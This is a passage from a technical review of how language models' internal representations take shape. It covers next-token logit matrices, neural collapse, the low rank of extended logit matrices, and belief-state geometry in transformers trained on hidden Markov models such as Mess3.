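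Noroozizadeh and colleagues traced the effect in a simpler network, modelled on the graph-embedding method Node2Vec, that scores pairs of nodes by the inner products of their vectors. In this network, ordinary next-token training made the slow patterns dominate even without a limit on the number of dimensions. The network also arranged the nodes more cleanly than the transformers did. The team has no corresponding explanation for transformers, whose intermediate layers can store part of the graph as a lookup table.

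## Matrices of contexts and continuations in place of word pairs

When a transformer memorises a graph, each context is a single node that recurs throughout training, so one can count which nodes follow it. One can do the same for ordinary text, using a table with a column for each distinct stretch of preceding text and a row for each next word. A larger table pairs each context with whole continuations instead of single words. Researchers have computed next-word tables from training text, but so far they have filled in continuation tables with a trained model's probabilities.

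### Scores as a product of two tables

If the rows of $W$ are the unembedding vectors of the words and the columns of $H$ are the final contextual representations, the scores (logits) of all words in all contexts are

$$L = WH$$

This looks like word2vec's product of word vectors, except that a network computes the columns of $H$. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) replaced the network with an unconstrained features model, adapted from work on image classifiers, that treats every column of $H$ as a free variable. They reasoned that a large enough network could produce any vector for any context, so only the training text and the loss should matter.

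Most words never follow a given context in the training text. To give such a word a probability of zero, the model has to push its score infinitely far below the others, so the vectors keep growing for as long as training continues. To find out which directions they settle into, the team added a small penalty on the size of the vectors and let it shrink to zero. In this limit, the logits split into two parts:

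$$L \approx L^{\text{in}} + R\,L^{\text{mm}}, \qquad R \to \infty$$

The finite part, $L^{\text{in}}$, sets the odds among the words that follow a context. If "snow" follows it three times as often as "ice", their scores differ by $\log 3$, or 1.10. The growing part, $L^{\text{mm}}$, separates these words from the ones that never follow it. Within each column, it gives every word that follows the context the same score, and every other word a score at least 1 lower.

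Among all tables that meet these conditions, $L^{\text{mm}}$ has the smallest sum of singular values. Singular values are the counterpart of eigenvalues for a table whose rows and columns represent different things. Each one measures how strongly a pattern over words is associated with a pattern over contexts. Up to an overall scale, the Gram matrices approach $U\Sigma U^\top$ for the words and $V\Sigma V^\top$ for the contexts, where $U$ contains the word patterns, $V$ the context patterns and $\Sigma$ the singular values.

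$L^{\text{mm}}$ is computed much like $M^\star$, but from cruder data. It depends only on the support matrix $S$, which has a 1 wherever a word follows a context at least once in the training text and a 0 elsewhere. The vectors for two contexts followed by exactly the same set of words therefore end up pointing in the same direction, even if one context usually continues with "snow" and the other with "ice". The finite part still reproduces the probabilities, but its share of the vectors shrinks toward zero.

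Finding $L^{\text{mm}}$ requires a computationally intensive optimisation, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with the centred support matrix $\tilde S$, which is $S$ with each column's mean subtracted. This matrix always meets the conditions, but another may have a smaller sum of singular values. They prove that the approximation is exact if every possible set of $k$ words belongs to exactly one context, and they give a numerical test that can confirm exactness in other cases.

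### Tests on short contexts

To test the theory, the team trained a four-layer transformer on an extract from TinyStories with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct five-word contexts, until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest value those data allow. The similarities between the transformer's final context vectors closely resembled those from the unconstrained model and from $L^{\text{mm}}$, and somewhat less closely those from the shortcut. For example, the vectors for "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" were closely aligned, because similar words follow both.

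For a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories, with about 100,000 distinct contexts, calculating $L^{\text{mm}}$ required too much computation, but the shortcut again matched the main pattern. In both cases, the theory predicted the geometry of a contextual representation from text alone.

The conditions were favourable, though, because these models had at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, which the proofs require. Large language models have vocabularies many times larger than the width of their residual stream, and their training stops well short of the lowest possible loss. The theory also assumes, without proof, that ordinary training approaches the same limit as training with a shrinking penalty.

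Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, interpreted the singular vectors. In a toy set of sentences such as "The organism that lives in water is", followed by the name of a plant or animal, the leading singular vector separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. This is close to the hierarchy that Nava and Wyart derived from a tree. A two-layer transformer learned the distinction between plants and animals within 20 passes through the data, and finer distinctions, such as whether an organism lives in water, between passes 40 and 200. A version of the theory that uses squared error predicts this order, because a singular vector with singular value $\sigma$ is learned after a time proportional to $1/\sigma$.

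On real text, the individual patterns were mostly hard to interpret. The team built tables of 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from TinyStories and from WikiText-2, a Wikipedia extract, and grouped the words by the signs of their values in the leading five to seven patterns. The groups included past-tense verbs and, in the Wikipedia text, months, though the grouping does not test whether the months are in calendar order. For GPT-2, the full table was too large to factorise, so the team took the patterns from the model's unembedding. The GPT-2 analysis therefore describes a trained model's geometry without deriving it from data.

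### Twelve contexts on a ring

A made-up example shows what the table does with translation symmetry. Take 12 contexts spread around the year and 12 seasonal words, and suppose that context $i$ allows only words $i$ and $i+1$, with word 1 coming after word 12. The support matrix is then circulant. Word $v$ follows contexts $v$ and $v-1$, so multiplying the table by a wave with $k$ cycles gives

$$e^{ik\theta v} + e^{ik\theta (v-1)} = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{12}\right) e^{ik\theta (v - 1/2)}, \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi}{12}$$

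The matrix maps a wave over the contexts to the same wave over the words, shifted by half a step and scaled by a singular value. The singular values are $2\cos(\pi k/12)$, or 1.93, 1.73 and 1.41 for $k = 1$ to 3. Translation symmetry therefore gives Fourier modes for contexts as well as for words. In the plane of the two lowest-frequency modes, contexts and words both form circles, and each context points halfway between the two words that can follow it.

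These are the singular values of the shortcut. The ring narrowly fails the test that would certify the shortcut, so the exact values for $L^{\text{mm}}$ differ. But the exact problem has the same symmetry, so it also has a solution made of Fourier modes.

The circle hardly stands out, because a word either follows a context or it does not, and sharp edges need fast waves. The table gives each wave's share of the variance among the context vectors, according to the shortcut, if each context allows one, two or six consecutive words:

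| Next words per context | Circle | First ripple | Second ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 29% | 26% | 21% |
| 6 | 61% | 0% | 22% |

With two words per context, a plot of the top two components would still show a circle, but modest noise could mix the ripple into it. For the months in word embeddings, the exponential kernel gave shares of 56 and 19 percent.

Behnia and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *How Cross-Entropy Shapes Representation Geometry*, found that the result for a ring also depends on whether contexts and words share vectors. When each node of the ring uses one vector as both context and word, training leads to a two-dimensional solution that recovers the ring. With separate vectors, the vectors grow without limit and spread over more directions as the number of nodes increases. A transformer computes its context vectors from the text instead of looking them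 up in the word table, so the case with separate vectors is the closer comparison.

### When every context is new

The ring depends on the training text containing each context with both of its next words. In real text, most long contexts occur only once, so their columns contain a single 1. When each context has only one next word, as in the first row of the table, every wave has the same strength and the order of the months is lost. Contexts with the same next word coincide, and any two contexts with different next words are equally far apart (for 12 words, their cosine similarity is −1/11).

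Vardan Papyan and colleagues found this arrangement in image classifiers in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Late in training, all pictures of cars get nearly the same vector, and cars are as far from trucks as from dogs. The prediction is clearly wrong for language, because models represent similar contexts with similar vectors.

Some networks learn a different geometry even though each training example has a single correct answer. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular addition, where the answers wrap around like hours on a clock, arrange the answers on a two-dimensional circle. Placing every pair of answers equally far apart would give a lower loss. If all vectors have length one and scores are cosines divided by $\tau$, then with many possible answers the circle's loss is higher by $\log I_0(1/\tau)$, where $I_0$ is a Bessel function. For scores between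 −5 and 5, the difference is 3.3 nats. So the labels alone do not determine the geometry that training reaches.

### Meaning that appears early and fades

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (*Structure Before Collapse*, 2026) tracked the geometry during training on an artificial language about colours and shapes. Each context consists of a unique ID number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes, as in "768 dark_red small_circle". The correct next word is one of eight labels, such as "red_circle". Each of the 800 contexts has a single label, so the table of contexts and next words does not show that a red circle is more like a red square than a blue square.

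The team trained transformers with one to eight layers for 10,000 passes through these examples. They compared the Gram matrix of the final-layer vectors with two predictions. The semantic prediction is that the similarity of two contexts is the number of attributes they share, which is 0, 1 or 2. Neural collapse predicts that only contexts with the same label are similar.

The Gram matrix's correlation with the semantic geometry peaked early in training, close to 1 in some models, and then declined, while its correlation with neural collapse kept rising. After 30 passes, the largest model's Gram matrix clearly showed shared colours and shapes, and after 10,000 it showed mainly the labels. Contexts with the same label also share both attributes, which could inflate the semantic correlation, but the early rise and later decline remained when the team compared only contexts with different labels.

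Larger models showed both stages more strongly, so, unlike in word2vec, the early geometry does not come from a shortage of dimensions.

Networks trained on two more complex languages went through the same stages, though less completely. In one of the languages, the position of a word in a grammatical tree determined which category the next word came from. Traces of the categories were still visible after 10,000 passes, especially in narrow networks.

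The semantic geometry can also last longer in layers further from the output. In the colour-and-shape language, contexts with a shared attribute could remain closer together in the earlier and intermediate layers while the final layer moved towards neural collapse. In the other two languages, the upper layers often showed both patterns at once, so the layers do not divide simply into early ones for meaning and late ones for labels. Still, a prediction that is correct for the final layer can evidently be wrong for a middle layer of the same network.

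### Letting contexts share words

The labels contain no information about shared attributes, so the semantic geometry has to come from the inputs. The unconstrained features model rules this out because each context has its own free vector, so learning about one context doesn't affect any other. In a real network, all contexts that contain "dark_red" use the same input vector for it.

*Structure Before Collapse* proposes a small correction. A context's vector becomes the sum of learned vectors for its tokens, scaled to length one. Let $B$ be a table showing which attributes belong to each label, and let $m$ be the number of contexts per label. Under simplifying assumptions, including word vectors that stay fixed in the equally spaced arrangement, the first training step changes the context vectors for the different labels roughly in proportion to

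$$W\,(I + m\,B^\top B)$$

The entry of $B^\top B$ for two labels is the number of attributes they share. Here $m$ is 100, and the simplified model treats all shades of a colour as one token. The step is then 401 times as strong along the contrast between red and blue as along patterns that depend on a specific combination of colour and shape, and 201 times as strong along the contrasts between shapes. These factors are $1 + 100 \times 4$ and $1 + 100 \times 2$, because each colour occurs with four labels and each shape with two.

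This update depends on how often each input token occurs with each label, so the theory again involves word co-occurrence. The context matrix $\Phi$ has a similar role in the first training steps of an attention-only transformer.

Later in training, the ID numbers undo the semantic geometry. Each context has its own ID, so changing the vector for that ID moves the context without affecting any other. The paper proves that the contexts end up in the equally spaced arrangement if training reaches the lowest possible loss. Without the scaling to length one, which stands in for the final layer norm, the semantic geometry would remain to the end.

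It is unclear how far large language models follow this path during training. The transformers in the experiment were trained on the same 800 contexts 10,000 times, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text about once, and its training may stop long before any semantic geometry fades. The shortest contexts in its text also recur with different next words, but the paper leaves open how much this helps.

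During pretraining, the number of directions that real models use drops, recovers and later falls again, which only loosely parallels the toy model's behaviour. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that in Pythia and OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the recovery coincides with the strongest memorisation of short word sequences. In the toy language, the number of directions also grows, from four to seven, in the move from attributes to labels, but the toy model does not predict the later fall.

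### Probabilities in place of counts

Another way to avoid the problem is to replace counts with probabilities. Even a context that occurs only once has several plausible next words, although a single occurrence shows only one of them. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) builds a theory on these underlying distributions. If a model predicts accurately, the distance between two words' vectors must track the difference between the words' context distributions. In a simulation with 16 groups of words, these two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79.

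The guarantee is weak for uncommon words. Its error term is $\sqrt{\epsilon/p}$, where $\epsilon$ is the model's average prediction error and $p$ is the frequency of the rarer word. On Wang's scale, context distributions differ by at most 1. Some month names make up roughly one in 10,000 tokens, and for a word that rare, keeping the error term below 0.1 requires a prediction error of less than one in a million.

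Nobody can observe the true distributions directly, but a trained language model assigns a probability to every continuation of every context, including contexts that have never occurred. These probabilities can fill a table of contexts and continuations with no gaps.

### Histories and futures

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, call this table the extended logit matrix. Each row belongs to a history $h$, which is any piece of text. Each column belongs to a future $f$, another piece of text, together with a token $z$ that could come after it. The entry is the model's log-probability for $z$ after the history and the future combined, minus the average over the vocabulary $\mathcal V$:

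$$\mathcal L_{h,(f,z)} = \log P(z \mid h, f) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{z' \in \mathcal V} \log P(z' \mid h, f)$$

A row contains everything needed to continue the history word by word, because $f$ can be whatever the model has generated so far.

This extended matrix can distinguish contexts that a table of next words barely separates, such as positions 20 and 60 characters into a 150-character line. If the same 90 characters follow each, the first line reaches 110 characters and the second is full, and the matrix includes that difference.

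The rank of a table is the number of linearly independent rows it has. If the only future is empty, the extended matrix is the ordinary table $WH$, whose rank cannot exceed the width of the residual stream. Longer futures remove this limit. If a model's scores were always a multiple of one fixed vector, the table of next words would have rank one. But the multiple could depend on the combination of history and future in any way, so the extended matrix could have a very high rank. A low rank in the extended matrix would therefore be a real finding about the model.

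Golowich and colleagues built a table from about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each future. In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the table's $i$th singular value falls roughly as $i^{-0.536}$. If the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of directions is enough for a given accuracy however large the table becomes. Below 0.5, the required number grows in proportion to the table. Most of the models tested were slightly above 0.5, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. A smaller OLMo model with its random starting weights had an exponent of 0.374, so this low-rank structure comes from training. It appeared early in pretraining and then weakened slightly, for reasons the team could not explain.

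An exponent of 0.536 is barely above the threshold of 0.5, so by the formula, using 100 times as many directions reduces the relative error by only about 15 percent. The fitted exponent also tends to fall slightly as the tables grow, so it might not stay above 0.5 for the full set of possible texts. A follow-up by the same team, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), measured the average error in the scores directly and found that it falls as the rank to the power −0.1. Halving the error would therefore take about 1,000 times the rank. "Low rank" here means that a modest number of directions captures the broad structure, while many more are needed for the finer detail.

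### Continuing one text with the scores of others

If the matrix has even approximately low rank, its rows mostly use a few directions, so one can approximate the row for a target text as a weighted sum of rows for other texts. The same weights should then predict how the target continues.

Golowich and colleagues tried this with the smaller OLMo model, 40,000 histories and 50 target texts. They found the weights by regression over 10,000 futures. To generate a word, they gave the model each of the other histories followed by the text generated so far, then combined the resulting scores using the weights. Over 15 tokens, the predictions were closer to those for the real target than were the predictions of the same model given only the last five tokens or those of an earlier training checkpoint.

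The method worked less well when the histories and futures used for the regression were random jumbles of tokens, but it still beat these alternatives. For a target text about a radio station in Oklahoma, some continuations mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa.

The weights had to be fitted to whole continuations. Fitting them to next-word scores alone produced a good first token, but the text soon became incoherent. This is direct evidence that a table of next words misses information about a context that matters a few words later.

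However, the method needs access to the target. The regression uses the model's scores for the target followed by each of the 10,000 futures, so its weights contain information about the text. The method also tends to improve after the first few tokens, probably because the model then has more of the generated text as direct input.

### The hidden state behind a low-rank table

If the rank is exactly $d$, a simple model can reproduce all the probabilities. It keeps a vector $x_t$ of $d$ numbers, which it uses to predict the next token and then updates according to the token that occurs:

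$$z_t \sim \text{softmax}(B_t\,x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = A_{z_t,t}\,x_{t-1}$$

Each token has its own matrix $A$ at each step $t$, and $B_t$ turns the vector into scores. Golowich and colleagues proved that a language model has this form if and only if its extended logit matrices have rank at most $d$ for every split of a text into history and future. The vector $x_t$ is then a complete summary of the past, much as an optimal predictive state is for a known data source.

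In the follow-up, Golowich and colleagues built a model of this kind with 4,000 dimensions by querying a small transformer trained on TinyStories. The new model generated mostly readable openings to children's stories. Their proof of learnability holds only if the error falls much faster with rank than it does in real models.

### Why rank does not fix a shape

A low-rank table gives every history a vector $\phi(h)$ and every column a vector $\psi$, and the entries are their inner products. But the choice of vectors is not unique. For any invertible matrix $G$,

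$$\phi(h)^\top \psi = \big(G\,\phi(h)\big)^\top \big(G^{-\top}\psi\big)$$

Stretching the history vectors and shrinking the column vectors to compensate changes none of the matrix's entries. If the histories for the twelve months lie on a circle, they could also lie on a long ellipse, so the entries don't determine the Gram matrix, which is what the static theory predicts. The unconstrained features model avoids this ambiguity because it penalizes word and context vectors equally, which divides each singular value evenly between them.

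Stretching preserves linear relations. On a circle of months, January plus July equals April plus October, and this stays true when the circle is stretched into an ellipse. In the OLMo measurements, linear relations between histories largely carried over from real futures to jumbled ones, and from one trained model to another. These relations are probably the most robust geometric information in the table.

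We also can't tell from the rank which patterns the table contains. If its entries depended only on the gap between a history's date and a future's date, the wave argument would again give Fourier modes, but another table of the same rank could have no calendar pattern. Because the entries come from a trained model, they describe what it has learned but don't derive it from text. The theory of $M^\star$ does provide such a derivation for word vectors.

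### What happens between input and output

Neither table describes the middle layers, because both depend only on the text that goes into a model and the probabilities that come out. Two transformers with identical outputs have identical tables, even if their layers work differently. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the extended logit matrix would reflect how the character count, the line width and the space remaining affect line breaks, but not the order in which the network computes those three quantities.

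A transformer also need not hold the summary vector $x_t$ at any single position. In the equivalent model, everything the past contributes to the future has to pass through $x_t$, but an induction head in a transformer can retrieve a word from hundreds of tokens back without the vectors in between having to carry it. The rank therefore doesn't indicate how many directions the residual stream uses at one token. The children's-story model has 4,000 dimensions, more than the 2,304 in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which is far larger than the network the children's-story model imitates.

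Wang predicts that if a network applies the same block repeatedly and each pass shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor, the intermediate vectors get closer to the best final vector with depth, up to a limit set by the block's accuracy. This happened in a simulation with a block of 4,112 parameters. Ordinary transformers have different weights in each layer, and their intermediate vectors don't always approximate the final one. For example, Llama 3.1 8B represents the number 14 before it outputs "February".

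## Belief states in transformers trained on hidden Markov models

Experimenters who write the rules that generate a text can fill in a table of histories and futures with exact probabilities, rather than estimates from a trained model. From these probabilities, they can calculate the best possible summary of the past. They can then train a transformer on the text and compare its vectors with a shape they worked out in advance.

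The data for such experiments usually come from a hidden Markov model (HMM), which has a few states that an observer can't see. At each step, the HMM moves at random to a new state or stays in the same one, and emits a token that the observer does see. Each token $z$ has a matrix $T^{(z)}$, whose entry $T^{(z)}_{ij}$ is the probability that an HMM in state $i$ moves to state $j$ and emits $z$.

Readers who know these matrices can work out how likely each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is the belief state, written here as a row $\eta$. When a token $z$ arrives, the new belief state is

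$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(z)}}{\eta\,T^{(z)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The update multiplies the old belief by the token's matrix and then divides by the sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. Two histories with the same belief state have the same probabilities for every continuation, however different their tokens are. For a known source, the belief state therefore gives what a table of word counts cannot: a rule for which contexts to treat as alike.

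### Two updates by hand

Mess3, the standard test source in this literature, has three states and three tokens. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays. The state it arrives in then emits its own token with probability $\alpha$ and each of the others with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, and with states and tokens both numbered 0, 1 and 2, the matrix for token 0 is

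$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0.03 & 0.03\\ 0.09 & 0.14 & 0.03\\ 0.09 & 0.03 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before any token arrives, all three states are equally likely. If the text starts with token 0, multiplying $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ by this matrix gives $(0.200, 0.067, 0.067)$, and dividing by the sum gives $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. If token 1 comes next, multiplying $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ by the matrix for token 1 gives $(0.096, 0.156, 0.052)$. These numbers add to 0.304, the probability that token 1 follows token 0. Dividing by 0.304 gives the new belief state, $(0.316, 0.513, 0.171)$.

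Three state probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves every point in the triangle by a fixed rule. The set of reachable points therefore consists of three distorted copies of itself, one for each possible last token. Each copy contains three smaller copies, one for each possible token before that, and so on. In Mess3 the result is a fractal, which is a good test because a network is unlikely to produce such a detailed figure by accident.

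### The fractal in a trained transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on ten-token Mess3 sequences, with $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$. For every possible input, they recorded the residual stream vector $a$ after the last layer. They then used least squares to find the matrix $W$ and constant $c$ that bring $Wa + c$ closest to the correct belief state.

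The fitted points showed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The map worked about as well on inputs left out of the fit. When the team shuffled the belief states among the inputs, all the fitted points fell near the centre of the triangle. The fractal sharpened gradually during training.

The linear map can stretch or shear the figure, so this test does not check lengths or angles. The static theory predicts the Gram matrix up to an overall scale, which determines angles and relative lengths. The Mess3 test also cannot show whether the network represents belief states or just next-token probabilities. In the example above, the probability that token 0 comes next is $0.26 + 0.22\,\eta_0$, where $\eta_0$ is the belief in state 0, so if a linear map can recover either the beliefs or the next-token probabilities, a linear map can recover both.

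A good linear fit can also come from the input alone. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on HMMs with four states and six tokens. Linear maps recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.78 to 0.93, depending on how clearly the tokens revealed the state. But they did almost as well on a transformer with random weights, and at least as well on a list of the last four tokens. Recent tokens determine most of the belief state in these HMMs, and even an untrained network passes on some information about those tokens. The shuffled control from 2024 cannot rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link to recent tokens. The improvement in fit during training is better evidence that the network learned something.

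That improvement has a limit. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on the same Mess3 source for ten times as many steps. The error of the linear fit kept falling, roughly as a power of the number of steps. In one network trained ten times longer still, the error eventually rose again and began to level off. A finite transformer cannot compute these belief states exactly, so training may settle on a nearby representation that the network can compute.

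### A source with no pair statistics

The Random–Random–XOR source tests the theory in a case where word counts are useless. It repeatedly emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Any two tokens are statistically independent, so every entry of $M^\star$ is zero and the static theory predicts no geometry. The belief states, however, form a pattern of 36 points, because a reader gradually works out the source's position in its three-bit cycle.

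Shai and colleagues found this pattern in a trained transformer. Distances between the network's representations of the 36 belief states matched the true distances between those states with an $R^2$ of 0.95. They matched the distances between next-token probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31, so the network separates histories that give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones.

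The pattern appeared only when the team joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector before fitting the map. This agrees with the theory, which requires the information to be available somewhere in the network, regardless of layer. The last layer can drop distinctions that do not affect the next token, because later positions can still read them from earlier layers. The longer vector also makes a good fit easier, because the linear map has more inputs.

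Belief states therefore cover correlations that pair counts miss, but the theory of optimal prediction does not predict where in the network their geometry will be or require it to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-written weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Something about training must favour the linear solution, and the theory does not explain what.

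### How attention approximates the update

The belief update processes the text one token at a time, and each step depends on the result of the previous one. An attention layer instead reads all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how one-layer transformers handle this difference. The transformers' vectors showed the fractal of belief states after the MLP, but a different fractal between attention and the MLP.

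The team derived this intermediate shape by asking what an observer could conclude from each earlier token on its own. Let $\pi$ be the belief state before any tokens, $b(z)$ the belief state after token $z$ alone, and $T$ the sum of the token matrices, which describes how the hidden state moves when the token is unknown. If $z_1,\dots,z_d$ are the tokens so far, the constrained update is

$$r = \pi + \sum_{n=0}^{d-1}\big(b(z_{d-n})\,T^n - \pi\big)$$

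Each term is the change that one token, $n$ positions back, would make to the belief about the present state if that token were the only evidence. No term depends on the others, so attention can add them in parallel.

In Mess3, each step multiplies any departure from $\pi$ by $1-3x$, or 0.55 in the example. For the text "0, 1", token 1 contributes $(-0.133, 0.267, -0.133)$. Token 0 contributed $(0.267, -0.133, -0.133)$ when it arrived, and one step later 0.55 times that remains. Adding both to $\pi$ gives $(0.347, 0.527, 0.127)$, which is close but not equal to the exact belief state.

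The formula makes predictions about the network's parts. A head's attention to a given token should shrink by a factor of 0.55 with each further position, whatever the tokens are. The value vectors, which are what the head adds to the residual stream, should point towards the three corners of the triangle. Up to a linear map, the value vector at position $s$ should be

$$v_s = \frac{1-3x}{A_{s+1,s}}\,\big(b(z_s) - \pi\big)$$

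where $A_{s+1,s}$ is the attention paid to position $s$ from the next position. At the second position there are only two tokens to attend to, so the first one gets an unusually large weight, and its value vector should be shorter to compensate.

Piotrowski and colleagues confirmed all of this in networks trained with $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. The one clear failure was that the input embeddings at the first two positions pointed the opposite way from the prediction. The formula for the value vectors relies on one measured quantity, the attention $A_{s+1,s}$, because the theory fixes the product of attention and value but not how the network divides it between the two.

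Some sources need more than one attention head. If $x$ is greater than 1/3, the factor $1-3x$ is negative. At $x = 0.5$ the source never stays in the same state, so a token that favours state 0 now is evidence against state 0 one step later and for it again after two. The weights should alternate in sign (1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on), but attention weights cannot be negative. Transformers with one head learned a distorted geometry and predicted worse. With two heads, the network used opposite value vectors for the two heads, and one head covered the even distances while the other covered the odd ones.

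The constrained update also connects this theory to word counts. Each term in the sum depends on a single earlier token, so the attention layer uses only pairwise statistics. In the Mess3 example, a token appears again $n$ positions later

$$1 + 0.32 \times 0.55^{\,n}$$

times as often as chance predicts. The excess fades at exactly the rate predicted for attention. One could therefore find the decay of attention by counting pairs of tokens at each distance, without knowing the hidden states or looking at a trained model. The attention mean fields of Adler and colleagues, by contrast, have to be measured. This shortcut depends on the simplicity of Mess3, where a single rate governs all departures from $\pi$ and the head can ignore which tokens it attends to.

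### What the MLP corrects

In the constrained update, a token adds the same amount whatever came before it. In the exact update, its effect depends on the evidence already gathered. The difference grows when the tokens agree:

| Tokens so far | Exact belief state | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
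| 0, 0 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| a long run of 0s | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |

When tokens reveal the state more clearly, the sum can exceed 1, so it is no longer a probability. With $\alpha = 0.85$ and the same $x$, a long run of 0s brings the exact belief in state 0 to 0.96, but the constrained value to 1.48. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the formula described the intermediate fractal best for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6.

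The MLP has to turn the sum into the exact belief state at each position separately. It can do this only if histories with different belief states have different sums, and in the trained networks the regions of the fractal stayed separate. The team describes the MLP's effect as a smooth warp that stretches some regions and compresses others, but has no formula for it. The theory predicts the MLP's input and output but doesn't explain how the weights turn one into the other.

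The combined computation also seems to work on sequences longer than those used in training. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that a transformer with 2.7 million parameters, trained on HMM sequences of 20 steps, kept tracking how uncertain an exact observer would be on sequences of up to 50 steps. The comparison used only the entropy at each position, so it could have missed differences between belief states with the same entropy.

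### Several hidden sources at once

A realistic text would depend on many hidden variables, such as topic, grammar and speaker, and the number of combined states grows very quickly as variables are added. But if the variables are independent, an observer can track each one separately. Suppose there are two variables with two states each, and the first states have probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. The four combined states then have probabilities 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. Storing these takes three numbers, since the fourth follows from the others, but the two original probabilities contain the same information. The saving grows exponentially with the number of variables.

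Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers save dimensions in this way. They ran five sources in parallel, three of which were Mess3. Each of the five has a belief state that varies in two dimensions. They encoded each combination of the five outputs as one of 432 tokens, so nothing in the text showed that a token had parts. A joint representation would need $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while a factored one would need only $5 \times 2 = 10$.

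Before training, the variance in a four-layer transformer with 120 numbers per position was spread over about 100 dimensions. After training, 11 dimensions held 95 percent of the variance, compared with 135 expected for a joint representation of the five sources. Models with up to 480 numbers per position, enough for the joint representation, also represented the sources separately. To find each source's subspace, the team varied that source's outputs while keeping the other four fixed. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 together, so they were nearly perpendicular. The separation was already visible in the input embedding.

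The small number of dimensions is less surprising than the comparison with 242 suggests. When the sources are independent, the log-probability of a token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five parts, so the scores for the next token need at most 12 dimensions, two for each source with three outputs and three for each source with four. A final layer that only predicted the next token would therefore have about the observed number of dimensions. In these sources, each belief state also corresponds exactly to a set of next-output probabilities, so the experiment does not test for information about the more distant future. The additive structure resembles the separate parts for season and grammar in the static theory.

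In a harder test, the team added noise by replacing each token with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. An observer then can't tell whether a token is genuine, and this uncertainty makes the five belief states depend on one another, so the factored representation loses information. At every noise level tested, the transformers' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, they later expanded, which recovered the lost accuracy. These transformers thus favor a factored representation early in training, but move away from it if it keeps the loss too high.

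In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on two sources that each respond to the other's outputs. Linear maps recovered both belief states with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When the team replaced one source's belief state with that from another sequence, the predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to the correct new values, although such edits worked less well for some other pairs of sources. They also showed that merging tokens into coarser categories can destroy the separation between the belief states. This could matter for language, where a single word often reflects several hidden variables.

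### Looking for belief states in large models

Nobody can write down the hidden states for natural language. In principle an HMM can generate any text, but it may need infinitely many states, and different HMMs can generate the same text. Shai and colleagues expect that the belief states for language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a model would have to compress them, and the theory does not yet predict which distinctions the model would keep. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that even for a known source, the theory describes an ideal predictor and does not predict how a network treats sequences that were not in its training data.

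One way around this is to give a large model text from a known source. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which six open models were prompted with 20,000 letters generated by an HMM, such as "F Q V F Q". The experiment used 40 HMMs, most of them designed for the study and so unlikely to be in any training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, linear maps recovered the belief states with a best-layer $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of HMMs, the activations contained clearly more information about the belief state than next-token probabilities could explain.

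Simpler explanations account for part of this. On most sources, Qwen3.5-9B, the main model tested, predicted about as accurately as an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. Three letters can form only 81 sequences of length four, so each occurs about 250 times on average in the prompt, and a model could do nearly as well by looking up earlier occurrences. Linear maps also fitted surprisingly well when the prompt kept only correlations between neighbouring letters, or no correlations, though usually less well than with the full source.

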